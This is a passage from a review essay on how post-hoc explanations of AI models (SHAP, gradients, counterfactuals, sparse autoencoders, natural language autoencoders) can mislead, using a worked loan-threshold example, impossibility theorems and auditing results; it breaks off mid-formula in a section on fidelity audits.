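# Misleading explanations in explainable AI, and the shortage of evidence from deployment

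## What an explanation of a model claims, and when it misleads

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for telling people why an AI system produced a given output. Work on this began before the field had its name. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, had a component that explained its advice, and in the 1990s researchers were working on ways to understand neural networks. Since then models have become more accurate and much harder to follow, and organisations have started using them to make decisions about loans, jobs and treatments, for which the people affected may reasonably ask the reasons.

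Most current methods produce *post-hoc explanations*, which are explanations of a model that was not designed to be understandable. A second procedure takes the model, and usually one input, and returns a statement about why the model behaves as it does. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, find some irony in using one complex algorithm to explain another. The statement can be false, or true but uninformative, and in either case someone may change a treatment or release a model because of it.

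### Five kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a score for its share in the output. The simplest version is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay put. LIME, a popular relative, fits a straight-line approximation to the model around one input and reports the slopes. SHAP comes from game theory and starts from an average. Fix some set J of a person's features, let the remaining features vary as they do in the population, and call the model's average output v(J). The score of feature j is then

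$$\Phi_j = \sum_{J} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(J \cup \{j\}) - v(J)\bigr]$$

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every set J that leaves out j. In words: how far does the average output move when one adds this feature to those already fixed, averaged over all the orders in which one could add them? Readers tend to take all these scores the same way, as a list of what mattered for this decision and what did not. Data scientists use them for debugging. Later on, doctors and loan applicants may see them too, and they draw bolder conclusions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, describe a doctor who reads SHAP scores as a guide to what would happen to the patient if someone treated the highlighted feature.

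A *counterfactual explanation* is an input that resembles the real one but gets a different decision. For example, a rejected applicant might be told that they would have got the loan with an income 200 dollars higher. Under the strict definition, it is the closest such input, which implies that any smaller change would leave the decision as it was. Practical software searches by rule of thumb and returns an input that is fairly close, with no guarantee that nothing closer exists, so the result only shows that the decision differs at that one point. The typical reader is the person affected by the decision, who wants to contest it or get a better one next time.

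The other kinds of explanation concern large neural networks, mostly language models. Two of them start from the network's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing an input. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The features have no names at first, so people label each one after inspecting the inputs that activate it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this step with methods that produce English directly. An SAE explanation therefore makes two separate claims, that the feature is active now and that the label correctly describes when it is active, and either can be true without the other. The readers of these explanations are mainly researchers. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal notes from the AI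 company's interpretability team, Der, Kamath and Thompson call SAEs "a valuable tool".

An *activation verbalizer*, which needs no dictionary, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) paired a verbalizer with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the verbalizer's text. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA). A related design, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The claim is that the text tells you what the model was representing at that moment. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural language autoencoders*, presents the method in the context of the safety tests the company runs before releasing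 a model. Neuronpedia (2026), a website where anyone can try NLAs, offers them as a way to read a model's "internal thoughts in plain English". That is a large claim, and a newcomer will probably take it literally.

*Written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, is the text a language model produces before its answer. No second procedure generates this text. It is part of the model's computation, because later words depend on earlier ones. Even if nobody intended it as an explanation, people read it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Read this way, it implies that these steps produced the answer and that nothing important is missing. Its readers include ordinary users deciding whether to trust an answer, who often see only a summary of the reasoning, and staff who monitor models for misbehaviour.

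### Fidelity, plausibility and stability

*Fidelity*, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes the model. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is true. *Stability* is whether the explanation stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, for instance when someone runs the method twice on one input, or on two very similar inputs with similar outcomes. These are separate properties, and even small examples can show an explanation that has one but lacks another.

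An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit explanation that cites "employment stability", which a loan officer would find plausible, when the model doesn't use it. Conversely, *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts sometimes doubt an accurate prediction after seeing a faithful explanation that contradicts what they know.

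An explanation's fidelity to the model is also distinct from its stability. Günther and colleagues mention a toy method that returns the largest number in the input. It is perfectly stable but has nothing to do with the model. Some models change their behaviour abruptly between neighbouring inputs, so a faithful explanation of them must change abruptly too, and smoothing it would make it more stable but less faithful.

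Martens and colleagues give an example of how an explanation can be plausible but unstable. In their example, software approximates a SHAP explanation with random sampling. Two runs on the same applicant and model, with different random seeds, yield different sets of "important" features. Each set may look sensible, and the applicant, who sees only one, has no reason to suspect that the other exists.

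Fidelity alone is also not enough. An explanation that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but, as Günther and colleagues note, useless. A definition of how explanations fail must therefore cover empty explanations as well as false ones.

### A loan refused at 29,900

Suppose a bank's model has one rule, which approves applicants who earn at least 30,000 a year and refuses everyone else. The model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Why does it refuse an applicant who earns 29,900?

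A gradient explanation reports the slope of the output at the applicant's income of 29,900. The output is 0 at both 29,899 and 29,901, so the slope is zero, and the applicant reads that income had no influence. But income is the only thing in the rule, and an extra 100 would have reversed the decision. The calculation is correct. The output is flat everywhere except at the threshold, where no slope exists, so almost every applicant gets a zero, whatever their income. Günther and colleagues make the same point about decision trees, which consist of such steps: a zero means only that no threshold lies exactly at the applicant's value.

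This case is less artificial than it looks, because random forests, a standard tool for tabular data, are large collections of trees built from steps like this one. Still, few banks lend by a one-line rule, and a competent engineer would be unlikely to explain one with a gradient.

Other methods do better here but have problems of their own. Suppose 60 per cent of the bank's applicants earn 30,000 or more. The average output is then 0.6, and the SHAP formula gives income a score of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 and every other feature a score of zero. That correctly singles out income, but an applicant on 5,000 also gets −0.6, so neither applicant can tell from the score how far they fell short. LIME's answer depends on how widely the software scatters its test points around the applicant. If they all lie less than 100 away, none reaches the threshold and the slope is again zero. The closest counterfactual,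 "approved at 30,000", tells this applicant all they need to know. A merely nearby counterfactual might be "approved at 36,000", which is true of the model but would lead the applicant to aim for 6,000 more than necessary.

A *misleading-explanation failure* occurs when an explanation is false or uninformative about the model on a point that its reader relies on. The zero gradient is an example because it gives no information about whether a raise would help, which is what the applicant wants to know, and the interpretation that income had no influence is false.

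The definition excludes two related problems. The first is a bad rule: an explanation can accurately describe the bank's rule even if the rule is bad at identifying people who repay. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and an explanation of the model can answer only the first question. The second problem is the applicant's own misreading, for example if the bank says "approved at 30,000" and the applicant concludes that the bank dislikes the neighbourhood.

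### Faults of the method, the reader and the provider

Bove and colleagues divide failures into those specific to the system and those specific to the user. Among system failures, they call an explanation *misleading* when the model's prediction is wrong or when the method is unfaithful to the model. They call it *contradictory* when its own parts clash, when explanations of similar cases clash, or when two methods disagree about one case. User-specific failures can occur even if the system works as its designers intended. The explanation may come in a form the user did not want, as with some doctors who were given feature scores but would have preferred alternative hypotheses. It may also contradict an expert's knowledge, or a cognitive bias may distort how the user reads it. For example, Bove and colleagues cite findings that any explanation, good or bad, tends to raise trust, and that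 people find longer explanations more plausible than shorter ones.

The loan case does not fit easily into this scheme. Bove and colleagues count gradient-based methods as faithful by design, because such a method evaluates a fixed formula and so always computes what it is meant to. By that standard the zero is faithful, and the applicant's trouble must be classified some other way. This seems too lenient on the method, since even a careful applicant could not work out the threshold from a zero. They also observe that, although many failures can be traced to the model, the explanation method or the user, some arise from a poor fit between them and cannot be attributed to any one alone. That describes the loan case better, because a gradient summarises a smooth function well but very poorly summarises one that changes in steps.

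Bove and colleagues briefly mention providers who want the reader to be wrong, while Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, builds a taxonomy around the problem. In this taxonomy, unintentional deception comes from the limits of the method or from human factors, and intentional deception works by fabrication, concealment or manipulation. Tekkesinoglu also describes a grey area between the two, in which the provider knows a method's limitations and wilfully ignores or exploits them.

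The loan rule shows why that grey area is hard to police. Suppose one bank uses gradients because its software offers them by default, while another has noticed that every applicant gets a zero and keeps the method because a zero gives nobody grounds to complain. The two banks send identical letters, so no one could tell from the letters alone which bank chose the method in good faith. Tekkesinoglu argues that practitioners, auditors and regulators have difficulty telling strategic misuse from a good-faith choice of method.

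An explanation can conceal what drove a decision without stating anything false. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells an applicant what combination of higher income, longer job tenure and smaller loan would have led to approval, but deliberately withholds the equally true counterfactual that the model would have approved her if she were a man. The applicant comes away with a false belief about what drove the decision, so this is also a misleading-explanation failure. The definition does not mention intent, which affects whom to blame and what to fix, but the applicant is equally misinformed whether or not the bank meant to mislead her.

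### When a falsehood does no harm

Some critics count any departure from the truth against an explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong", and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, draws on the philosophy of science to reply that this standard would condemn much of physics. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas particles as if they never interacted, though they do. The London Tube map similarly shows winding tunnels as neat lines. Philosophers call such deliberate distortions *idealizations*, and both of these are very successful.

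Sullivan compares the gas law with a nitrogen model that failed. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads travel only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This simplification put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms and was later dropped. The gas law also contains falsehoods, so the nitrogen model can't have failed simply because it contained them.

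Sullivan follows the philosopher Michael Strevens in holding that an idealization is legitimate if it distorts only what makes no difference to the thing one wants to understand. The ideal gas law passes this test at low pressure and high temperature, where the interactions between particles that it leaves out hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Each term added to the equation to account for them changes the result very little. An explanation that distorts distance from the road fails the test, because distance made a great deal of difference to who was polluting whom.

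Sullivan turns this into a possible test for explanations of models, called *elimination*. The experimenter removes the input features that the explanation marks as irrelevant and checks whether the model's decision stays the same. The zero gradient fails this test badly, because it marks income as irrelevant and the bank can't apply its rule without income. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had carried out this test.

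Despite this argument, Sullivan still concludes that feature attributions and counterfactuals both run a considerable risk of distorting things that do make a difference. Freiesleben and König are more forgiving in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023). They count the idea that XAI methods can be "wrong" among the field's misconceptions, because an explanation has to be simple and so must neglect some aspects of the model. They say this is why there are many methods, each suited to a different aspect. That is a fair reply to objections to simplification as such, but it does little for the applicant on 29,900, who received one explanation and was not told which aspect it neglected.

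Sullivan's argument sharpens the definition by showing how much depends on the words "a point that its reader relies on". An engineer might only want to know whether a rounding error of one unit in the income field could have changed the outcome. At 29,900 it could not, and the zero gradient correctly indicates this. The same gradient that misleads the applicant gives the engineer a true belief, though at 29,999.50 the engineer would be wrong too. So whether an explanation misleads depends on the reader's purpose as well as on the model. Sullivan concludes that counterfactuals meant to tell people what they can do may leave out the main reason for a decision if nobody can change it, provided the provider makes clear that this is advice and not an account of how the model decided. The drawback of any definition of this kind is that one cannot apply it by measuring the model alone, because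 one also needs to know what readers do with explanations.

### What deployment adds

The loan rule on paper does not change, and anyone can look up the answer. *Deployment conditions* are the circumstances in which explanations are given once a system is in use: real users, changing inputs, updated models, providers with a stake in the explanations, and no reference answer to check against.

An explanation can change even when the model stays the same, because of *data drift*, a change over time in the inputs a deployed model receives. Suppose a recession lowers incomes, and the share of applicants at or above 30,000 falls from 60 to 40 per cent. If the bank recomputes its averages, the SHAP score for an income of 29,900 shrinks from −0.6 to −0.4. Income now appears to matter less, although neither the rule nor the applicant's position under it has changed. If the bank keeps the old averages,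 it compares each applicant with the population from before the recession.

An explanation can also become misleading when the model is updated. Suppose an applicant is told "approved at 30,000", finds a better-paid job and reapplies, but the bank has since raised the threshold to 32,000. The explanation was correct when it was given but no longer applied when the applicant relied on it. Bove and colleagues recommend checking whether the explanation method still suits the model whenever the model changes.

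The readers of explanations also change. According to Martens and colleagues, they are mostly researchers, data scientists and subject specialists during development. In deployment, they also include managers, customers, regulators and auditors, whose needs partly conflict. Many of these readers are in a hurry, and few know how the method works. Sullivan points out that the ideal gas law succeeds partly because its audience knows enough physics to see where the idealization lies. A lay loan applicant has no comparable knowledge of the explanation method, and a busy loan officer has little time to acquire it.

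Providers of explanations are seldom neutral. A manager who has to justify a system's output to customers would rather give them an explanation they accept than one they dispute. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, ask how far people can trust automatic explanations when there are economic incentives to build dishonest AI. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, suggest that studies of which explanations people find most satisfying, though meant to help designers, could also help someone who wants to deceive.

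The missing reference answer is probably the hardest of these conditions to deal with, and it is harder for some kinds of explanation than for others. A counterfactual is a claim about inputs and outputs, so anyone with access to the bank's model can check it by entering 30,000 and seeing what comes out. The applicant cannot do this, but an auditor might be able to. Even the developer has no comparable way to check a verbal description of an activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, labels such descriptions "plausible" or "implausible" rather than "true" or "false", because the researchers have no ground truth for the underlying computation. Even when a description says that a baking recipe is about dogs, they write that it is unlikely to be right but that they cannot rule it out.

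## Proofs about how much an explanation can tell its reader

Even without a reference answer, one can work out mathematically how much a reader could learn from an explanation at best. Günther and colleagues do this for a reader who knows what kind of model the bank uses, but not which one. Call the class of all models of that kind $\mathcal{F}$. Once the reader learns the output of the bank's model $f$ for an applicant $x_0$, they can discard every model in the class that would have given a different output. Once they receive the explanation $E(f,x_0)$, they can also discard every model that would have come with a different explanation. This gives two shrinking sets of candidates:

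$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: E(g,x_0)=E(f,x_0)\}$$

An explanation is *informative* if, for some finite set of other inputs, it rules out at least one combination of outputs that the models in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ could give, ignoring coincidences of probability zero. Discarding a few candidate models isn't enough to meet this definition. If the explanation rules out no combination on any such set, the reader knows no more than before about how the model would treat anyone else, or the same applicant after a raise.

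The zero gradient in the loan example fails this test. It rules out only the decision trees with a threshold at exactly 29,900, and a tree with its threshold a fraction of a cent away would make the same decisions about other applicants.

Günther and colleagues argue that it is fair to grade a local explanation on inputs other than the one it explains. All the popular methods compute their explanations by probing the model at other inputs, they say, so an explanation necessarily constrains what the model can do there. The objection that a local explanation is only supposed to justify one decision seems weak for loan applicants anyway, because the applicant earning 29,900 wants a prediction for another input, an income of 31,000.

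The set-up otherwise favors explanation methods, because it assumes that the provider is honest and that the software computes every gradient and average exactly.

### Results for four methods

The theorems cover *anchors* as well as gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule such as "income below 30,000 and no savings", together with the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

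| Method | Uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is | Informative if the reader knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable, even with a limit on its steepness | differentiable, with limits on both steepness and curvature |
| Counterfactual (nearby, not necessarily closest) | differentiable, or a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth, or a function that changes no faster than a fixed rate (a *Lipschitz* function) |
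| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |

The proof for gradients is short enough to sketch with a single feature. Let $g$ be any differentiable model that agrees with $f$ at $x_0$ but has a different slope there, and choose any other inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$. To show that the gradient is uninformative, one needs a model with $g$'s outputs on all the other inputs and $f$'s slope at $x_0$. Adding a small wave to $g$ produces one:

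$$\tilde g(x)=g(x)+\frac{1}{k}\,\sin\bigl(k\,[f'(x_0)-g'(x_0)]\,(x-x_0)\bigr)\,\varphi(x)$$

Here $\varphi$ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at $x_0$ and falls to 0 before the nearest other input. At $x_0$ the sine is 0, so the output stays the same. The slope of the added term at $x_0$ is $f'(x_0)-g'(x_0)$, so $\tilde g$ has the same slope as $f$ there. At the other inputs the bump is 0, so $\tilde g$ equals $g$. Since $g$ was arbitrary, the reader can't rule out any combination of outputs.

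The formula also shows why a limit on steepness alone doesn't help. Raising $k$ makes the wave as low as one likes, and with a suitable bump the new model is never much steeper than $f$ or $g$. But the trick needs the slope to change from one value to another within a tiny distance, which takes high curvature. A reader who knows that the curvature is limited can therefore use the slope at $x_0$ to infer something about the model at nearby inputs.

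Requiring a model to be simple on a large scale doesn't make its gradient informative either. Günther and colleagues consider models that stay within a narrow band around a straight line but may wiggle inside it. These models look linear, but their slope at $x_0$ depends only on the wiggle.

SHAP has a similar problem, even though it averages over the whole population instead of only the neighbourhood of one input. The SHAP scores at $x_0$ depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. If the features are continuous, other applicants almost never share one, so a deep enough tree can enclose each of them in their own tiny region, give them any outputs, and still produce the same SHAP scores for $x_0$. The result holds even for sums of one-feature functions, the standard example of models that SHAP explains well,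 if those functions are deep trees.

If an anchor rule holds for 95 per cent of the people it covers, a deep decision tree can place the other 5 per cent anywhere, so any particular person might be an exception. A counterfactual that is nearby, but not necessarily the nearest, fixes the decision at one other input and does not constrain it anywhere else.

A few explanations remain informative even for these enormous classes, including an anchor with no exceptions and a counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest, because both show that the model makes the same decision throughout a region. A gradient also becomes informative for models of limited steepness if the provider guarantees a bound on how fast the gradient changes nearby. Ordinary software doesn't provide such guarantees.

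The positive results for simple models show that explanations are informative, but not how informative they are. A decision tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, the regions within which its output is constant. The applicant's own decision accounts for one leaf and a counterfactual for another, so at most six remain for everyone else, which is a real restriction. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves, and a counterfactual accounts for only one of them, but it is still informative by the definition. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation carries. For gradients, they leave open how tight the limit on curvature must be for explanations to be useful in practice.

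### Two models with the same SHAP scores

The SHAP proof assumes continuous features, but many real features are yes/no. Günther and colleagues write that many of their results hold under weaker assumptions. However, people often share the same values on yes/no features, so the argument about tiny regions no longer works. A small example shows what a reader can and can't conclude from SHAP scores in that case.

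Suppose a model uses two features, a permanent job and savings. They are independent, and half of all applicants have each. Two candidate models give these scores:

| | Neither feature | One feature | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With two features, the SHAP formula reduces to an average over the two orders in which one can fix them:

$$\Phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

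For an applicant who has both features, each feature scores 0.125 in both models. Model A's average over all applicants is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. Fixing either feature as present raises the average to 1, and then fixing the other adds nothing, so each feature's score is ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0 = 0.125. Model B's average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/4, which is also 0.75. Fixing either feature leaves the average at 0.75, and then fixing the other raises it to 1, so each feature's score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.125.

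The applicant therefore sees the same output, 1, and the same two scores whichever model the bank uses. But if she loses her job, model A's output stays at 1 and model B's falls to 0.5. If she also loses her savings, A's output falls to 0 and B's returns to 1.

These scores count as informative because the two SHAP values constrain the model's outputs for the only three other kinds of applicant. Solving the equations shows that an applicant with just one of the features must get the same output whichever feature it is. If that output is $b$, the output with neither feature must be $2-2b$. Since outputs lie between 0 and 1, $b$ can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, with models B and A at the two ends of that range. So the applicant has learned a fair amount about the model but still can't tell whether losing her job would leave her score unchanged or halve it.

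Günther and colleagues prove more generally that SHAP is informative if the model is constant on the cells of a known grid. The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output, so they reveal that average. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, as the example illustrates.

### Answering questions from feature scores

Anyone who uses only the SHAP values to judge whether losing her savings would lower this applicant's score must give the same answer for models A and B, and will be wrong about one of them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this kind of ambiguity is widespread. Its theorems cover attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a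 baseline, such as the model's average output. It is linear if adding two models together also adds their attributions. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method that sums gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

If the class of models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet, then in the worst case, using these methods' scores to infer the model's behaviour is no better than random guessing. The theorem guarantees that such cases exist within the class, but a proof of this kind can't establish how often they occur among the models people train. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they aren't complete, and gradients do give the right answer to questions about very small changes. For larger changes, anyone with access to the model can remove the savings from the input and run the model again.

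An impossibility theorem in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions with one score per feature can't represent even extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated features. The paper proposes scoring groups of features together instead. It describes the earlier result of Bilodeau and colleagues as the unsurprising failure of a linear attribution on a highly non-linear model. The theorem is compatible with the positive results of Günther and colleagues, who require only that the reader learn something, whereas *Sum-of-Parts* requires the scores to reproduce what the function does.

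Correlated features also cause problems when a bank updates its model. Income and tax paid carry nearly the same information, so this year's model may rely more on income and next year's on tax, with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and always put one feature above the other. In this example, a faithful ranking puts income first for one model and tax first for the other, so it does not stay the same. The core argument takes four lines, and the paper includes a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

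The ranking misleads people who take it as a lasting fact about how the bank judges applicants, but not those asking only about this year's model, since the model is different.

### What outsiders can check

Collecting many explanations doesn't help applicants get around the negative results. In the 2025 version of their paper, Günther and colleagues state that a set of explanations of any size is uninformative if each explanation in it is uninformative. This is easy to see with gradients, because one can add a separate small wave to the model's function at each applicant who received an explanation.

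A consumer group could still use a pile of letters to at least check whether the bank's explanations fit its decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out how many letters this would take. They treat an explanation as a region around the applicant plus a simple rule meant to imitate the model there. Anchors already have this form, and gradients and LIME fit it with some interpretation. An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the model for more than a chosen share of the people in the region, and the auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad. The auditor sees the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people, but can't choose the model's inputs.

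To test one applicant's explanation, the auditor needs other applicants from the same region. If the region contains one person in a million, a sample of ten thousand will probably include nobody else from it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly as $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the population in the smallest region. To rule out the possibility that an auditor could combine weak evidence from many regions with a few sampled people in each, they constructed models for which seeing fewer than a certain number of people per region gives no information about the quality of the explanations.

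If the sample is too small, then for every auditing strategy there is some model and some set of explanations on which it fails at least a third of the time. This result needs only mild assumptions about the data, chiefly that at least one feature varies continuously. The same paper also gives an auditing procedure that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to $1/\lambda$, so the size of the regions is the main factor in how many cases an audit needs.

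The formal evidence on how small the regions are comes from one artificial dataset, in which the data lie on three concentric spheres and the model gives the middle one a different label from the other two. If a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere is meant to apply within a ball, then either it is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than a billionth of the data. For real methods, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue informally that an explanation of one image is so specific that it would fit hardly any other natural image.

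Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations, which seems too strong for loans. They accept that anchors can be auditable on tabular data with few features. In the earlier example, the anchor "income below 30,000, therefore refused" covers 40 per cent of the bank's applicants, so a modest sample would expose it if it were badly wrong. The theorem also doesn't cover SHAP, which specifies neither a region nor a rule. Nor does it apply to an auditor who can query the model freely, which is why they want auditors to have more access. Even a successful audit of this kind wouldn't show that the explanations are sound, because an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead in some other way.

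Two later papers look at other ways to help an outsider check a provider's explanations. *ExpProof* (2025) uses cryptography to bind the provider to one model for all inputs and to prove that the provider ran LIME correctly on it, without revealing the model. This would stop a bank from inventing explanations, but a correctly computed explanation can still be uninformative. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows how knowing the kind of model can help. Its example is a rule that favours one gender above an income of 50,000 and the other gender below it. No linear model can behave like this, so an outsider could catch a bank that claimed to use a linear model but gave explanations that followed this pattern.

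### A title that became a question

Günther and colleagues first published their results in September 2025 as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. In the revision of 30 November 2026, they changed the title to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* The new title suits the theorems better. In the 2025 abstract they announced "a rigorous mathematical rejection" of the idea that one can explain any model, but in the same paper they proved that exception-free anchors and strictly closest counterfactuals are informative for trees of any depth. They also described the 2025 results as applying to images as well as tables, whereas the revision lists its focus on tabular data as a limitation.

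The revision also changed the definition of an informative explanation. The 2025 version used *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. To compute it, one draws some inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by coin flip, and measures how closely the best model in the class can match the labels, averaged over many draws. An explanation was informative if the models left in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ did strictly worse at this than those in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The new definition only requires that the explanation make some combination of outputs impossible, and the revision shows that every explanation that passes the old test also passes the new one. The popular methods still fail this easier test for complex classes, so the negative results are stronger in this respect, even though the new title is milder.

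The stronger wording is still in use. The programme of NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, lists a December talk by von Luxburg called "Why informative explanations only exist for simple functions", which also covers the consequences for the European AI Act. The abstract limits the title's claim to "most of the widely used post-hoc explanations".

### Explanations of what happens inside a network

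All of these theorems treat a model as a function from inputs to outputs, whereas sparse autoencoders and activation verbalizers describe the activations inside a network. Two networks can give identical outputs on every input but compute them in quite different ways. The framework of Günther and colleagues treats such networks as the same function, so an accurate description of how they differ inside would count as uninformative. The theorems therefore give no direct reason to trust or distrust a feature label or a verbal description of an activation. One could try to rebuild the framework with a class of networks in place of a class of functions, but this would raise the separate problem of whether data can determine a finding about a network's internals.

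*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves a much broader result, about AI in general. An AI that performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both completely faithful and short enough to understand. The proof measures the environment's complexity by the length of the shortest program that could reproduce its behaviour. If that program is very long, then either the AI predicts badly or any completely faithful explanation of the AI is very long.

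This looks right, but it concerns *complete* faithfulness, which readers seldom need if Sullivan is right about idealizations. Researchers have to test the methods on real networks to find out whether the short explanations people get from large networks are true on the points that matter to them.

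## Tests of feature attributions and sparse autoencoders against baselines

The most common test of a feature attribution is to remove the input features that the explanation ranks highest, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change a lot. The main difficulties are deciding how to remove the features and what to compare the result with.

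### Deletion and insertion scores

For images, researchers usually run the test in two directions. *Deletion* starts with the full image and removes regions in order, most important first. *Insertion* starts with a blank or blurred image and puts the regions back in the same order. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to its original answer and $d$ is the number of regions, the two scores are averages over all the steps:

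$$\text{deletion}=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}p(\text{image without the top } i),\qquad \text{insertion}=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}p(\text{only the top } i)$$

Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure that a photograph shows a dog, and an explanation ranks four regions by importance. Removing them in that order leaves probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the deletion score is their average, 0.225. Putting them back in the same order gives 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so the insertion score is 0.7. Researchers often report the difference, here 0.475, as the explanation's fidelity. A worse ranking would remove and restore the dog later, which would lower the difference. Each step of insertion resembles Sullivan's elimination test, since only the lower-ranked regions are missing.

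But a model needs a complete input, so the tester has to replace any feature they remove. In the earlier loan example, the applicant's income is 29,900, just below the bank's threshold, and an explanation correctly identifies income as the deciding factor. If the tester replaces that income with zero, the bank still refuses the loan, so the explanation appears to be wrong. If the tester uses an average income of 45,000 instead, the bank approves the loan, and the same explanation appears to be right.

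The altered input may also be unlike anything in the training data, since few real photographs contain black squares and few real applicants have a mortgage but no income. When the output changes, the score is the same whether the model has lost the evidence it was using or is behaving erratically on a strange input.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, measured how much fidelity scores depend on what replaces the pixels. On one image classifier, their own method scored 0.466 when they replaced pixels with zeros and 0.261 when they blurred them. An older method, RISE, fell from 0.267 to 0.198, and integrated gradients fell from 0.191 to 0.160. The three methods ranked in the same order in both tests, and again when random noise was the replacement. A fidelity score of 0.47 therefore means little by itself, but comparisons between methods are somewhat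 more reliable.

### Methods that optimize the score

Møller and colleagues optimize these scores directly by training a second network to rank the pixels of an image so that the highest-ranked ones, shown alone, preserve the classifier's answer. On four classifiers and 1,000 images, the network's average fidelity was 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE and 0.294 for plain gradients. On one older classifier, however, it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE.

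Training on the test is sensible for anyone who accepts the score, and the paper's title states that condition openly. But while a high score from a method that wasn't trained on the test is some evidence that it has found what the model uses, a high score after such training mostly shows that the training worked. In principle, the ranking network could learn which scattered pixels keep the classifier's prediction at "dog" on a mostly black image, even if the classifier relies on other pixels in ordinary photographs. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, and the example heatmaps centre on the dog, but the score could not reveal it if it had.

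Better evidence would therefore come from tests that the method did not train on. Møller and colleagues offer several tests, but two of them overlap with the training. The comparison of zeros, blur and noise uses the same three replacements as the training. Another metric measures how much of the image one must remove to change the predicted class, and it also fills the gaps with zeros. Their method gave the most stable explanations when they added a little noise to the input, which is an advantage, but this test measures stability rather than fidelity.

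Using a single ranking also means assuming that the best set of ten pixels contains the best set of nine. Møller and colleagues call this "arguably unrealistic" for many real models. Their method still runs when the assumption fails, but then no single ranking can give the best set at every size.

### An audit in which fidelity stayed near 0.62

Deletion tests are also in use on tabular data. In August 2026, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, reported an audit of SHAP and LIME on models that predict the severity of malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar. The data had 83 features and 253 records. For each of 30 test cases they replaced the top $k$ features with their averages and computed

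$$F_k = 1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x\text{ without top }k)|}{|f(x)|}$$

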